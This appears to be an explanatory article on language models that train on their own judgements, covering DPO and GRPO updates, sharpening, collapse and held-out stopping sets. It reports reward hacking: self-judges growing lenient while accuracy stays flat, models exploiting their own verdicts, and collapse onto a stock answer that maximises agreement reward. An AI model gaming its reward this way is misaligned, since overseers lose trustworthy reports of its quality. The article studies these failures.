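# When to stop a model that trains on its own judgements

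## How a model comes to train on its own judgements

A self-training loop trains a language model over repeated rounds, using the model's own outputs or judgements as the training signal. In the best-known form, the model answers a set of prompts and grades its own answers, and a training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make answers like the well-graded ones more likely. The adjusted model then answers the next set of prompts and grades those answers.

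Once a language model has learned to continue text, developers train it further to follow instructions, usually using human comparisons, in which people read two answers to a prompt and mark the better one. In the standard recipe, a separate network called the reward model learns to predict those comparisons. Developers then freeze the reward model and train the language model to score well on it. Human comparisons are slow and expensive to collect. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) also objected that a frozen reward model cannot improve along with the language model, so they dropped the separate network and had the language model grade its own answers.

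A *judge* is the model when it grades answers, one at a time or in pairs, and a *critique* is the judge's written reasons for a verdict. Some loops add a *checker*, which is the same model or a copy of it, to audit the judge's reasoning. A *gold label* is a verdict from outside the loop that the experimenters treat as correct. A *checkpoint* is a copy of the model saved at one point in training.

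### One round of the loop

Yuan and colleagues started from Llama 2 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. They first fine-tuned it on 3,200 human-written examples of following instructions and 1,630 examples of grading answers. After that, each round ran as follows.

1. A separate, fixed model wrote new prompts in the style of the human ones.
2. The model in training wrote four answers to each prompt, with enough randomness in the sampling for the answers to differ.
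3. The same model graded each answer out of 5, with one point each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise, and a short justification before the score. Grades vary from one attempt to the next, so it graded every answer three times and the experimenters took the average.
4. The answer with the highest grade became the preferred member of a pair and the answer with the lowest grade the rejected one. If the two grades were equal, the experimenters threw the pair away.
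5. A preference-optimisation algorithm updated the weights on these pairs, and the resulting model began the next round.

The first round of self-grading produced 3,964 pairs and the second 6,942. No person checked whether the preferred answer in any pair was better.

### How grades become updates

The algorithm in step 5 was Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, designed to learn from comparisons without a separate reward model. For each pair, the update raises the probability of the preferred answer $y_w$ and lowers that of the rejected answer $y_l$. It measures both against a frozen reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model as it stood when this stage of training began. The loss for one pair is

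$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $\sigma$ squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the method resists moving away from the reference. Pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round get more weight. The judge's grades appear nowhere in the formula. They decide which answer is $y_w$ and which is $y_l$, and then they drop out, so a 4 against a 1 trains the model exactly as a 4 against a 3 would.

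Group-relative reinforcement learning keeps all the answers. The technical report *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced the method under the name GRPO. The model samples a group of answers to one prompt, a grader scores each of them, and the algorithm turns each score $r_i$ into an *advantage* by subtracting the group's average and dividing by its standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

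Answers with a positive advantage become more likely and answers with a negative one less likely, in proportion to its size.

Suppose the judge scores four answers 1, 2, 3 and 4. The average is 2.5, and the standard deviation is about 1.12 if we divide by the number of answers. *RecurSE* (Liu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), a preprint whose loop trains a judge with this kind of update, uses that formula. The table lists the advantages for this group and some others.

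| Scores from the judge | Advantages |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | −1.34, −0.45, +0.45, +1.34 |
| 5, 6, 7, 8 | −1.34, −0.45, +0.45, +1.34 |
| 10, 20, 30, 40 | −1.34, −0.45, +0.45, +1.34 |
| 4, 2, 3, 1 | +1.34, −0.45, +0.45, −1.34 |
| 3, 3, 3, 4 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, +1.73 |
| 4, 4, 4, 4 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

Adding four points to every score the judge gives doesn't change the training update, and neither does multiplying every score by ten. Rafailov and colleagues similarly prove that, for DPO, adding to the reward any amount that depends only on the prompt changes neither the preferences nor the best model under them. The order of the scores does matter. In the fourth row, the judge has swapped the best and worst answers, so the update pushes the model towards the worst answer at full strength.

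The last two rows are less obvious. In the group 3, 3, 3, 4, the top answer leads by only one point but gets a larger advantage than the top answer in the evenly spread group. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that dividing by the standard deviation magnifies differences in groups with little variation. When a model grades itself, one mistaken grade in an otherwise unanimous group can therefore change the model a good deal. When every answer gets the same score, the advantages are all zero and, as *RePO* (2025) points out, the training signal vanishes. Generous grading can cause this by pushing every grade to the top of the scale, but until then it doesn't harm the update.

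The quality of such a training loop depends on how often the judge correctly ranks two answers to the same prompt. *Pairwise judgement accuracy* measures this directly. It is the share of answer pairs, drawn from labelled examples held out of training, on which the judge picks the answer that the gold label marks as better. A judge that guesses at random scores 50%.

### What the first self-rewarding model achieved

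Yuan and colleagues measured pairwise accuracy against human rankings from the Open Assistant collection of conversations, on examples they had kept out of training.

| Model | What it had trained on | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Human instruction examples | 65.1% |
| Iteration 1 | The same, plus examples of grading | 78.7% |
| Iteration 2 | The same, plus pairs graded by iteration 1 | 80.4% |
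| Iteration 3 | The same, plus pairs graded by iteration 2 | 81.7% |

The numbers rise at every step, but most of the rise came before the model had trained on any of its own grades. The 13.6-point gain between the baseline and iteration 1 came from training on examples of grading, which the experimenters had kept only where the scores agreed with human rankings. The two self-graded rounds then added 1.7 and 1.3 points. Even these gains are striking, because the pairs in those rounds contained answers to ordinary prompts and almost nothing that looked like grading. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the model got better at following instructions in general, including instructions to grade. But the gains are small, the table gives no error margins, and the test rankings came from the same collection as the grading examples.

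The answers improved more visibly. With GPT-4 as the judge, iteration 2 beat iteration 1 on 55.5% of 256 test prompts and lost on 11.7%, and iteration 3 beat iteration 2 on 47.7% and lost on 12.5%. The experimenters also rated answers to 50 prompts blind and saw the lead over the baseline widen. Performance in mathematics and logical reasoning improved little. The average answer more than doubled in length between iterations 1 and 3, and since graders of all kinds tend to favour long answers, some of the apparent gain may come from padding. Yuan and colleagues point this out. They ran three iterations in one setting, called the results preliminary, and expected the effect to saturate.

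### Improving the answerer and improving the judge

In the loop just described, every training pair consists of two answers, so the loop directly trains the model only to answer. Any improvement in its judging is a by-product. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) identified this as a weakness because, if the model's judging does not keep pace with its answering, it soon has nothing more to learn from its own grades or learns to exploit their flaws.

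The remedy in that work was to train the model on judgements as well. A single model, Llama 3 8B, wrote seven answers to each prompt and graded each answer eleven times. For the answer whose grades disagreed most, it then acted as a "meta-judge" (a checker, in the terms above), comparing the judgements two at a time, in both orders, to decide which was more accurate. The best and worst judgements formed a preference pair, and DPO trained the model on these pairs alongside the pairs of answers. After four rounds, the model's length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of instruction-following, was 39.4%, compared with 35.5% for an otherwise similar loop without judge training. However, the experimenters trained the judge only in the first two rounds, and the meta-judge's growing biases hindered further judge training.

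Liu and colleagues train only the judge. Other models write the answers, and the whole reward comes from a copy of the judge that scores the judge's reasoning. A better judge is useful because it can later label data for training a model that writes answers. When they trained a 27-billion-parameter model on preference pairs from the improved judge, its score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, rose from 80.9 to 81.5. Training on pairs from the original judge instead lowered the score from 80.9 to 79.0.

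*J-Zero* (2026) trains an answerer and a judge together, on the argument that a fixed judge limits progress. A judge that learns from pairs it has labelled itself may reinforce its own biases, so *J-Zero* ranks the two answers in each pair by the roles of the models that wrote them rather than by the judge's scores. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey by Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), organises 1,250 papers around the distinction between improving a model's behaviour and improving its evaluator.

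What to measure depends on whether the loop improves the answerer or only the judge. A loop that improves the answerer keeps producing new answers, so a judge that ranked last month's answers correctly may fail on this month's. If the loop improves only the judge, the answers can stay fixed, and one can compare successive checkpoints on the same labelled material.

Some self-training loops have no judge and reward an answer for matching the one the model gives most often. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) analyses these majority rewards but excludes self-judging models from its theory, so its results may not apply to them.

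### Where outside information can enter

An *external anchor* is information about what is correct that comes from outside the model being trained, such as human labels, unit tests for code, or known answers to mathematics problems. Every loop starts from a model already trained on human data. Once the loop is running, an anchor can enter at three points: the reward, the decision to stop, and the final test.

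Anchoring the reward to known answers has the strongest effect. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained small Qwen3 models on grade-school mathematics with the same algorithm and data, using either the model's own verdicts or a check against the known answer as the reward. With its own verdicts as the reward, the model's judge accepted 14 percentage points more of its answers, while accuracy stayed flat. With the known answers as the reward, accuracy rose by 3 percentage points, and the gap between the judge's pass rate and the true accuracy barely changed. However, this reward requires a correct answer for every training prompt. Essays, summaries and medical advice have no such answer key, and the cost of labels is what made self-grading attractive.

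An anchor in the stopping decision takes far less labelling. The experimenter measures the model from time to time on a *held-out set* of labelled examples never used in training. Liu and colleagues use 100 prompts with about 250 human-verified verdicts and measure every ten steps over a run of 200. Their labels affect the result only through the choice of one checkpoint from about twenty, which adds very little information compared with a label on every training example. Yuan and colleagues used a weaker anchor. Every 200 steps they had Claude 2, a model from another company, compare the latest answers with those of the previous checkpoint on 253 prompts. Claude 2's preferences are not gold labels and may share some of the judge's biases, but they come from outside the loop.

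The final test can show whether the stopping decision was right only if it played no part in that decision. If someone picks the checkpoint with the highest score on some set, that score overstates how good the checkpoint is, because it was highest partly by luck.

| Experiment | Reward | Stopping decision | Final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | The model's own grades | Claude 2's comparisons on 253 prompts | GPT-4, human raters, human rankings |
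| Liu and colleagues | A score from a copy of the judge | Human-verified set of 100 prompts | Four benchmarks unlike the training data |
| Zhou, self-graded run | The model's own verdicts | Fixed number of rounds | Known answers |
| Zhou, control run | Known answers | Fixed number of rounds | Known answers |

When a paper describes a loop as running without external anchors or gold supervision, the description usually applies only to the column headed "Reward". Liu and colleagues call their loop closed but say they need a human-verified set to decide when to stop. Nearly all the work in the survey by Chen and colleagues likewise combines an automatic training signal with people who audit the outcome. The stopping methods with the best evidence still use a small labelled set. Running to the end of a fixed budget needs no labels, but in Liu and colleagues' main experiment it produced a judge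 that did worse than the untrained one on two of the four final benchmarks.

### Which checkpoint to keep

The stopping point is often chosen after training ends. The published algorithm for RecurSE trains to the end of its budget, saves a copy of the model whenever the held-out measurement reaches a new high, and returns the last copy saved. With enough compute, one can train past the best checkpoint and return to it, so the practical question is which checkpoint to keep, and on what evidence.

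The model's own scores are the easiest evidence to collect, and they usually rise, but a rise is ambiguous. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) explains that when one set of weights both answers and judges, the measured reward can go up because the answers got better or because the judge became more lenient towards answers the model was already giving. The reward curve looks the same either way. Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, list rising acceptance scores combined with falling external correctness among the basic risks of self-improving systems. In Zhou's self-graded runs, the judge's pass rate climbed from 72% to 94% while the share of correct answers stayed near 20%, so the pass rate alone gave no reason to prefer the earlier checkpoint.

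## Why the loop improves at first and then drifts

When a model supplies its own reward, the reward tends to go to answers the model already favours, so training makes those answers more common. Researchers call this *sharpening* because it narrows the model's spread of possible answers. Accuracy rises if the favoured answers are mostly right, but mistakes become more frequent if they are mostly wrong.

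### Sharpening on a single question

The simplest case is a loop that rewards agreement. Suppose the model answers a question twice, independently, and an answer goes into the training data only if both attempts produce it. If the model gives answer $i$ with probability $p_i$, both attempts land on $i$ with probability $p_i^2$. Once the model has learned to reproduce the frequencies in that data, its new probabilities are

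$$p_i' = \frac{p_i^2}{\sum_j p_j^2}$$

so each round squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1. Take a question on which the correct answer starts at 0.40, a popular mistake at 0.45, and some other answer at 0.15.

| Round | Correct answer | Popular mistake | Other answer | Chance that two attempts agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.400 | 0.450 | 0.150 | 0.385 |
| 1 | 0.416 | 0.526 | 0.058 | 0.453 |
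| 2 | 0.381 | 0.611 | 0.008 | 0.519 |
| 3 | 0.280 | 0.719 | 0.000 | 0.596 |
| 4 | 0.132 | 0.868 | 0.000 | 0.771 |
| 5 | 0.023 | 0.977 | 0.000 | 0.956 |

The correct answer gains probability at first because it takes it from the third answer. Once the third answer has almost gone, the correct answer loses probability to the popular mistake. Dividing $p_i'$ by $p_i$ shows that an answer's probability grows exactly when it is above $\sum_j p_j^2$, the number in the last column. The correct answer meets this condition at the start (0.400 against 0.385) but not one round later (0.416 against 0.453). *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* derives the same condition for gradual training with an agreement reward.

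The last column is also the average score the model would give itself, and it rises in every round, even in rounds where the correct answer is disappearing.

If the correct answer instead starts at 0.45 and the mistake at 0.40, the arithmetic is the same with the two columns swapped. The correct answer climbs from 0.45 through 0.53, 0.61, 0.72 and 0.87 to 0.98, and only someone who knows the right answer can tell this case from the previous one.

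Most loops without a judge use majority voting, with a reward of 1 for each attempt that matches the model's most common answer. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) shows that the ideal update for this reward multiplies the odds of the majority answer by $e^{1/\beta}$, where $\beta$ again sets the resistance to moving away from the reference model. The paper proves that the majority answer's probability converges to 1 if that answer never changes and every update raises its share. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) contains a similar proposition, which holds whether or not the majority answer is correct. The correct answer in the table starts in second place, so under majority voting it shrinks from the first round instead of rising temporarily.

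For any reward $r$, the ideal update multiplies each answer's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales, so the formula also applies to a judge's scores. If those scores stayed fixed, repeated updates would concentrate the model on the answer the judge scores highest, even if the model rarely gave that answer at the start. Unlike voting, a self-judging loop can therefore overturn a wrong majority when the judge ranks the right answer first. This is an extrapolation, since He and colleagues don't analyze general self-rewarding models, and in most real loops the judge changes along with the answers.

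### Many questions, one set of weights

A benchmark score averages over many questions. Suppose the correct answer starts ahead, with probability 0.45, on 30% of them and behind, with probability 0.40, on the other 70%. Repeated squaring raises average accuracy from 41.5% to 44.9% and then 45.0%, before lowering it to 41.2%, 35.3% and eventually 30%. If the correct answer starts ahead on half of the questions, accuracy climbs from 42.5% to 50% and stays there. In this simple model, sharpening moves accuracy towards the share of questions on which the model's initial favourite answer was correct. Accuracy can therefore rise and then fall, but it would not get close to zero unless almost all the favourite answers were wrong.

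In real training runs, accuracy can rise and then fall. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, on the majority answer among 32 attempts, and compared this with the same training on known answers. They tested both versions on three held-out sets of competition problems. At its peak, the self-labelled model had roughly double the original model's accuracy, and on two of the three training sets it matched the peak of the run with known answers. On the third training set, DAPO, which has 17,398 harder problems, the self-labelled model peaked after 400 to 600 steps at about 75% of the labelled run's final accuracy. It then got worse while the labelled run kept improving. Its self-assigned reward jumped just as its accuracy fell.

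He and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, on DAPO. Majority voting kept pace with known answers at first and sometimes did better. After that its reward went on rising while accuracy dropped, both on the training problems and on the held-out ones. They also tried four rewards based on the model's confidence in its own text, and these failed in different ways:

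- Rewarding the total probability of an answer made the answers too short, because every extra word lowers the product.
- Two rewards for low average uncertainty led to repetitive text, since a repeated phrase is easy to predict.
- A reward called self-certainty, which favours a sharply peaked choice of each next word, degraded slowly, as majority voting did.

The fall is probably so deep because one set of weights answers every question. Shafayat and colleagues point out that a model earns the maximum agreement reward by giving the same answer to every prompt. After the collapse, they found that the outputs were nearly random text followed by a stock final answer that hardly depended on the question. *Co-rewarding* (2025) describes a milder form, in which the reasoning stays mostly orderly but the model puts a consistent wrong answer in the answer box. In both cases, the model has found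 a shortcut that earns reward on all questions at once, which is different from becoming surer of its favourite answer to each.

He and colleagues have some evidence that separates the two. They trained for 600 steps on random subsets of DAPO ranging from 32 problems to 16,384. The runs on 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, and those on 512 or more collapsed. When they repeated the three smallest sizes with three random seeds, none of the 32-problem runs collapsed and all of the 512-problem runs did. In a harsher test, they picked 32 problems on which the model's majority answer was nearly always wrong. The model converged on the wrong answers, but its accuracy on separate competition problems still improved. This suggests that reinforcing wrong answers isn't enough to ruin a model. It is more likely that training on more problems leads to collapse because a model can memorise one answer for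 each of 32 problems, whereas thousands of problems push it towards a rule that covers them all. Both papers suggest a similar explanation, but neither tests it directly.

To study sharpening by itself, He and colleagues chose 25 problems at random and trained the model on each one separately with a confidence reward. In 22 of the 25 runs, the model's top answer stayed right or stayed wrong, and the model only became more confident in it. In two runs the top answer went from wrong to right, and in one it went from right to wrong.

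### Better answers without new information

Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, call a loop *epistemically closed* to the extent that its training targets, evaluators and evidence all come from the same family of models, with no independent signal of correctness. A result from information theory, the data-processing inequality, limits what such a loop can learn. Let $M$ be some fact about the world, $D$ the data the learner has seen, $B$ its background knowledge, and $Y$ whatever it produces from them. Then

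$$I(M;Y) \le I(M;D,B)$$

where $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Processing can lose information about $M$ but cannot add any. However many rounds a closed loop runs, it won't learn the outcome of an experiment whose result never reached it.

The inequality sets an upper limit, and a model may be far below it. Zenil and colleagues illustrate this with a search. Suppose an object is in one of eight boxes, so that the contents of the boxes hold 3 bits of information about where it is. Someone who has time to open only four boxes finds the object half the time, gaining 3 bits, and otherwise narrows it down to four boxes, gaining 1 bit, for an average of 2 bits. The searcher can learn more by opening more boxes, even though this adds no data.

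Sampling many answers and taking a vote is a search of this kind, and training on the result lets the model reach it in a single attempt. In the example where the correct answer leads on half of the questions, single-attempt accuracy rises from 42.5% to 50%, which is what a majority vote over many attempts would have scored before any training. In practice the vote can also improve a little. When Shafayat and colleagues trained on the unlabelled test questions themselves, the majority answer was right somewhat more often after training than before.

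A self-judging loop has more room to improve when checking an answer is easier than producing it, a difference known as the *generation-verification gap*. He et al. tested this on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Finding a combination takes search, but checking one takes only arithmetic. The model attempted 4,000 training puzzles and was rewarded according to its own verdicts on whether its answers were right. Around step 200 the verdicts became less accurate as the model began to exploit them. Then they recovered, and the share of puzzles actually solved kept rising. An instruction-tuned version of the 1.7-billion-parameter model went from solving just over 60% of held-out puzzles to more than 80%. He et al. count this reward as external, but the verdicts came from the model being trained, so the reward had no external anchor.

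In Zhou's self-graded runs on grade-school mathematics, by contrast, accuracy stayed flat while the pass rate climbed. The task may explain the difference, since checking the solution to a word problem often means solving the problem again. But the models and prompts also differed, and in the Countdown experiment the base model improved with only one of two judging prompts. Chen and colleagues' survey found a similar pattern across the field. They ranked sources of feedback from formal proof checkers down to a model's unaided opinion of itself, and reported that researchers had demonstrated weaker self-improvement with sources lower in the ranking.

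### Declines that need no faulty judge

Lin (2026), in *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, trained Qwen-2.5-7B on competitive programming tasks, with the reward set by an automatic code grader, not the model. In one run with one random seed, the share of tasks solved at the first attempt rose from 25% to 81% in the first 50 steps and was close to zero by step 200. Lin also ran chains of ten 20-step training campaigns, at two model sizes and with several seeds, and saw the same rise and fall.

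These runs used REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm. Switching to GRPO raised the 7-billion-parameter model's average score at the end of a chain from 11.8% to 20.7%, but within each campaign the score still dropped about 17 points from its peak. Lin attributes the drop to continued optimisation, which narrows the model around brittle patterns that happen to correlate with reward and so reduces the variety of its solutions.

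A collapse does not by itself show that a judge went wrong, and an external reward doesn't remove the need to watch for collapse. But the reward can still make a difference. On DAPO, Shafayat and colleagues compared two runs that differed in the source of their labels. The run with known answers kept improving after the self-labelled run had started to fail.

Repeated training on a model's own output can also lose variety with no reward involved. Work on *model collapse*, the degradation of generative models trained on the output of earlier ones, studies this effect. Zenil and colleagues begin with the ideal case. If a successor learns to imitate a model perfectly, it is simply a copy, so imitation gives no direction for improvement. Real training sees only a finite sample of outputs. Measure variety by the chance that two attempts differ, $V = 1 - \sum_i p_i^2$. If each generation copies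 the answer frequencies in $N$ samples from the one before, then on average

$$V_{\text{next}} = \left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\right)V$$

In a model of pure copying with 100 samples per generation, half of the variety is gone after about 69 generations. Rare answers tend to vanish first, and an answer missing from one generation's samples never comes back. Zenil and colleagues don't claim that this model describes neural networks in general.

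Regularisation, the penalty that keeps a fitted model simple, can make a model improve and then get worse as it trains on its own predictions, a practice called *self-distillation*. In ridge regression, a linear method with such a penalty, each fit multiplies the pattern along a given direction in the data by $d/(d+\lambda)$, where $d$ measures how much the data vary in that direction and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. Refitting to the model's own predictions applies the same factor again. With $\lambda = 1$, each fit keeps 90% of the pattern in a strong direction with $d = 9$ and 50% in a weak one with $d = 1$. After three fits, 73% of the strong pattern and 12.5% of the weak one remain, which helps if the weak direction held mostly noise. After twenty fits, only 12% of the strong pattern remains, and the model has lost most of what it had learned. Language models are not linear,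 so this is an analogy, but in ridge regression the rise and fall happen without deliberately wrong labels or an exploited judge.

### Is the decline inevitable?

He and colleagues say that rewards computed from a model's own outputs all eventually collapse, some later than others. The evidence is good for the model they studied most. When they varied four training settings across five such rewards, nearly every combination eventually degraded, and the most stable one they could put together still collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

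Some of their own results don't fit the general claim. The runs on small subsets didn't fail, and neither did DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a model already fine-tuned on reasoning examples, whose self-assigned rewards stayed more than 80% accurate throughout its run on DAPO. It might have failed in a longer run, but no finite run can rule that out for any model. The experiments support a narrower claim, that on large sets of hard problems, rewards for agreement or confidence usually stop helping within a few hundred to a thousand steps, and they hurt models with weak starting judgement soonest.

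*Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) attributes the drift to the training data rather than the reward. In its loop, Qwen3-4B-Base writes short Python programs and then predicts their output. A gate runs each program twice and admits it to training only if it works and prints the same output both times. Before training, the model predicts the output correctly 14% of the time.

| Reward during training | Accuracy with the gate | Accuracy without it |
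|---|---|---|
| Based on the programs' real output | 71% | 0.2% |
| Based only on the model's own answers | 67% | 0.7% |

With the gate in place, a reward that never uses the real output works almost as well as one that uses it. Without the gate, the model fills its training data with programs that have no stable output, and the agreement reward is higher for bad programs than for good ones. The gate has to be strict. Letting in 5% of the failing programs left accuracy almost unchanged, but widened the gap between the self-assigned reward and true accuracy on the training data from 0.16 to 0.44. When 40% were let in, accuracy was 0.4%.

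This result is impressive, but it doesn't show that a closed loop can work, because the gate is a Python interpreter, which is an external anchor. The gate helps a surprising amount, given that it only establishes that a question has a definite answer and doesn't give that answer to the reward. Questions without definite answers can't fully explain collapse, though, because majority voting also collapsed on the problems in DAPO, which all have definite answers. In a simplified programming language where every valid program has exactly one output, Pu and colleagues found that removing the gate did little harm when the reward used real outputs. Without the gate, however, the agreement reward lowered accuracy from 53% before training to 18%. Even with the gate, fewer than 1% of newly written programs qualified by late in training, and learning stalled once the model had worked through the stored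 ones.

Another remedy is to keep using real data. Zenil and colleagues report that models can collapse if they replace their data with synthetic output in each generation, but can avoid the damage if they add that output to earlier data. They also calculate how much outside data is enough in a simple case. If a fraction $\alpha_t$ of each update comes from the true distribution and the rest from the current model, the share of the initial error that remains is the product of the factors $(1-\alpha_t)$ over all updates.

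If the outside share $\alpha_t$ shrinks as $1/2, 1/3, 1/4, \ldots$, 1% of the initial error remains after 99 rounds, and the error tends to zero even though the outside share does too. If $\alpha_t$ shrinks faster, as $1/4, 1/9, 1/16, \ldots$, half of the initial error remains forever. The paper uses this result to correct an earlier, stronger claim that every round needs some fixed minimum of outside data. The calculation treats each update as an exact blend of two distributions. Gradient training doesn't work that way, so the calculation doesn't establish how many labels a language model needs.

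Several loops have also run for a few rounds without declining:

- *MM-Zero* (2026), in which a vision-language model trains on tasks of its own making, reports average accuracy of 50.7% before training, 54.1% after three rounds and 56.6% after five.
- *RemoteZero* (2026), a loop for geospatial reasoning, went from 63.2% after its first round to 71.3% after its sixth. Progress was levelling off by then, but it continued when the experimenters enlarged the pool of training questions.
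- *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026) tracks the accuracy of self-made labels directly and finds that it rises over three rounds.

These results suggest that self-training does not do damage from the start. They are weaker evidence about what happens eventually, because a loop that later declines can still improve for its first few rounds. Round counts are not directly comparable, since one round can contain many training steps. *MM-Zero* also has its model write code that must run before an image can appear, so part of its feedback comes from outside the model.

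### What makes the useful phase longer or shorter

The model's starting judgement seems to matter most. In He and colleagues' runs, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B failed by step 40, but a version fine-tuned to follow instructions improved for a while before it collapsed. Models differed enough that the researchers propose using the time to collapse as a measure of the model itself.

Difficulty matters because a model's most common answers to hard questions are more often wrong. When Shafayat and colleagues kept only the easiest third of DAPO, the model trained for three passes over the data without collapsing and performed nearly as well as one trained on the full set with known answers. They could identify the easy questions without labels by measuring how often the model's attempts agreed.

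Updating the labels as the model changes shortens the useful phase. Shafayat and colleagues also trained a model on a fixed set of labels, which were the original model's majority answers. Training became much more stable, and performance was comparable to that of the loop with fresh labels. The fixed labels contain the same initial mistakes, so training is probably more stable because the model can no longer get reward by giving the same answer to every question. However, fixed labels can't improve as the model does, a limitation that Yuan and colleagues also saw in frozen reward models.

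Training settings also affect when the collapse happens. He and colleagues found that it came sooner with very small batches, or with 32 attempts per question instead of 8. Pressure to keep answers varied delays or prevents it. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* analyses a pull of strength $c$ towards giving all possible answers equal probability. With ten possible answers and nearly equal starting preferences, $c$ must be above 0.10 to keep the model from committing to one answer. If one answer already holds half of the probability, $c$ must be above about 0.28, so preventing collapse takes less pressure early on. Because this pressure treats all answers alike, it cannot lift a correct answer above a wrong one that is already ahead. In a trial on mathematics problems, a bonus for rare answers kept more correct answers among the model's attempts but lowered its accuracy on a single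 attempt.

None of these factors predicts when a particular run will peak, but the peak can be easy to find with labelled problems. In Shafayat and colleagues' DAPO run, accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on every held-out set they tried. Stopping when accuracy peaked on 1% of DAPO, about 170 problems with known answers, gave a model close to its best on all the other sets.

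## Building the held-out set

Shafayat and colleagues used about 170 problems to measure how well the model answered. A set that measures a judge takes more work to build, because each item needs a prompt, at least one answer for the judge to grade, and a gold label. Whoever builds it has to decide which prompts to use, where the answers come from, who labels them, how hard the items should be, how many to collect and when to replace them. The source of the answers matters most if the loop also trains the model that writes them.

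### Which prompts

The held-out prompts should resemble the training prompts, because reinforcement learning applies the reward model only to those prompts and the current model's answers to them, as *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out. Accuracy on a benchmark with different prompts and other models' answers may therefore be misleading.

The prompts should still be absent from training. In a self-training loop, the model can't memorise the gold labels because they never enter the reward, but training changes its behaviour more on the prompts it sees than on others. In He and colleagues' run on 32 problems with wrong majority answers, for example, a score on the training problems would have shown the wrong trend.

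A reworded prompt is nearly the same test, so removing exact duplicates is not enough. Liu and colleagues began with RubricHub, a collection of prompts that come with grading rules, and split it by cluster so that no group of similar prompts or similar rules fell on both sides. Their held-out set, SV-HARD, has 100 prompts, 20 each from chat, instruction-following, medicine, science and writing. Each prompt comes with an answer and an average of 2.5 rules, and the judge marks each rule YES or NO. Using equal numbers of prompts keeps any one domain from dominating the average, but each domain has only about 50 rules. At 75% accuracy, the margin of error on 50 rules is at least 12 points, so the set can't show which domain is getting worse unless the decline is large.

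The prompts should also differ from those in the final tests, which must play no part in the stopping decision. For *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark for reward models, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) took about 70% of the prompts from unreleased questions people had asked chatbots. They compared the prompts with twenty widely used evaluations to rule out overlap, and manual checks then cut roughly 3,000 candidates to 1,865.

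### Why old answers are not enough

The clearest evidence comes from Zhou's self-graded runs, where the judge's pass rate rose from 72% to 94% while accuracy stayed near 20%. In each of two rounds, Qwen3-4B wrote four answers to each training question from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and judged them without seeing the known answers. Zhou then trained the model with DPO on pairs of one accepted and one rejected answer.

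*Discrimination* is the rate at which a judge accepts correct answers minus the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. On the model's own answers to 1,319 test questions, it fell from 0.313 to 0.059 in one of the three runs, and it fell similarly in the other two. The judge accepted about 96% of correct answers before and after the drop, but the share of wrong answers it accepted rose from 65% to 91%.

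These numbers can be converted to pairwise accuracy. Suppose the judge compares a correct answer with a wrong one, picks the one it accepts if it accepts only one, and otherwise picks at random. Its expected accuracy is then $(1 + \text{discrimination})/2$, which here falls from 66% to 53%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

The gap between the pass rate and the truth also follows from the judge's error rates. Let $a$ be the share of answers that are correct, $f_p$ the false-positive rate (the share of wrong answers the judge accepts) and $f_n$ the false-negative rate (the share of correct answers it rejects). The judge passes $a(1-f_n)$ of all answers rightly and $(1-a)f_p$ wrongly. Subtracting the true accuracy $a$ from the total gives

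$$\text{gap} = (1-a)\,f_p - a\,f_n$$

Before training, $a$ was 0.209, $f_p$ was 0.651 and $f_n$ was 0.036, so the formula gives $0.791 \times 0.651 - 0.209 \times 0.036 = 0.507$. This matches the measured pass rate minus $a$, which is $0.716 - 0.209 = 0.507$. The judge was therefore far too generous before the loop had run, and an audit at the start would have shown this.

Since $f_p$ can't exceed 1, the gap can't exceed $1-a$. Zhou found gaps near this limit when accuracy was low and small gaps when it was high.

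| Setting | Accuracy before training | Largest possible gap | Gap after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, answering without reasoning | 0.209 | 0.791 | 0.735 |
| Qwen3-8B, answering without reasoning | 0.320 | 0.680 | 0.620 |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning first, on a variant of the problems | 0.836 | 0.164 | 0.086 |
| Qwen3-4B on TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy | 0.893 | 0.107 | −0.041 |

The most dramatic figures thus come from an artificial setting, in which the experimenter kept the model's accuracy low by forbidding it to reason. Low accuracy also occurs naturally on hard tasks. When Qwen3-1.7B wrote programs with full reasoning, about 30% passed their unit tests, and the gap was already 0.275 before any self-training. A strict judge reduces the danger. Llama-3.1-8B accepted only 13% of its own wrong answers at the start, and its pass rate and accuracy diverged less. Chance also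 plays a part. With Gemma-3-12B as both answerer and judge, the pass rate inflated in three of five runs.

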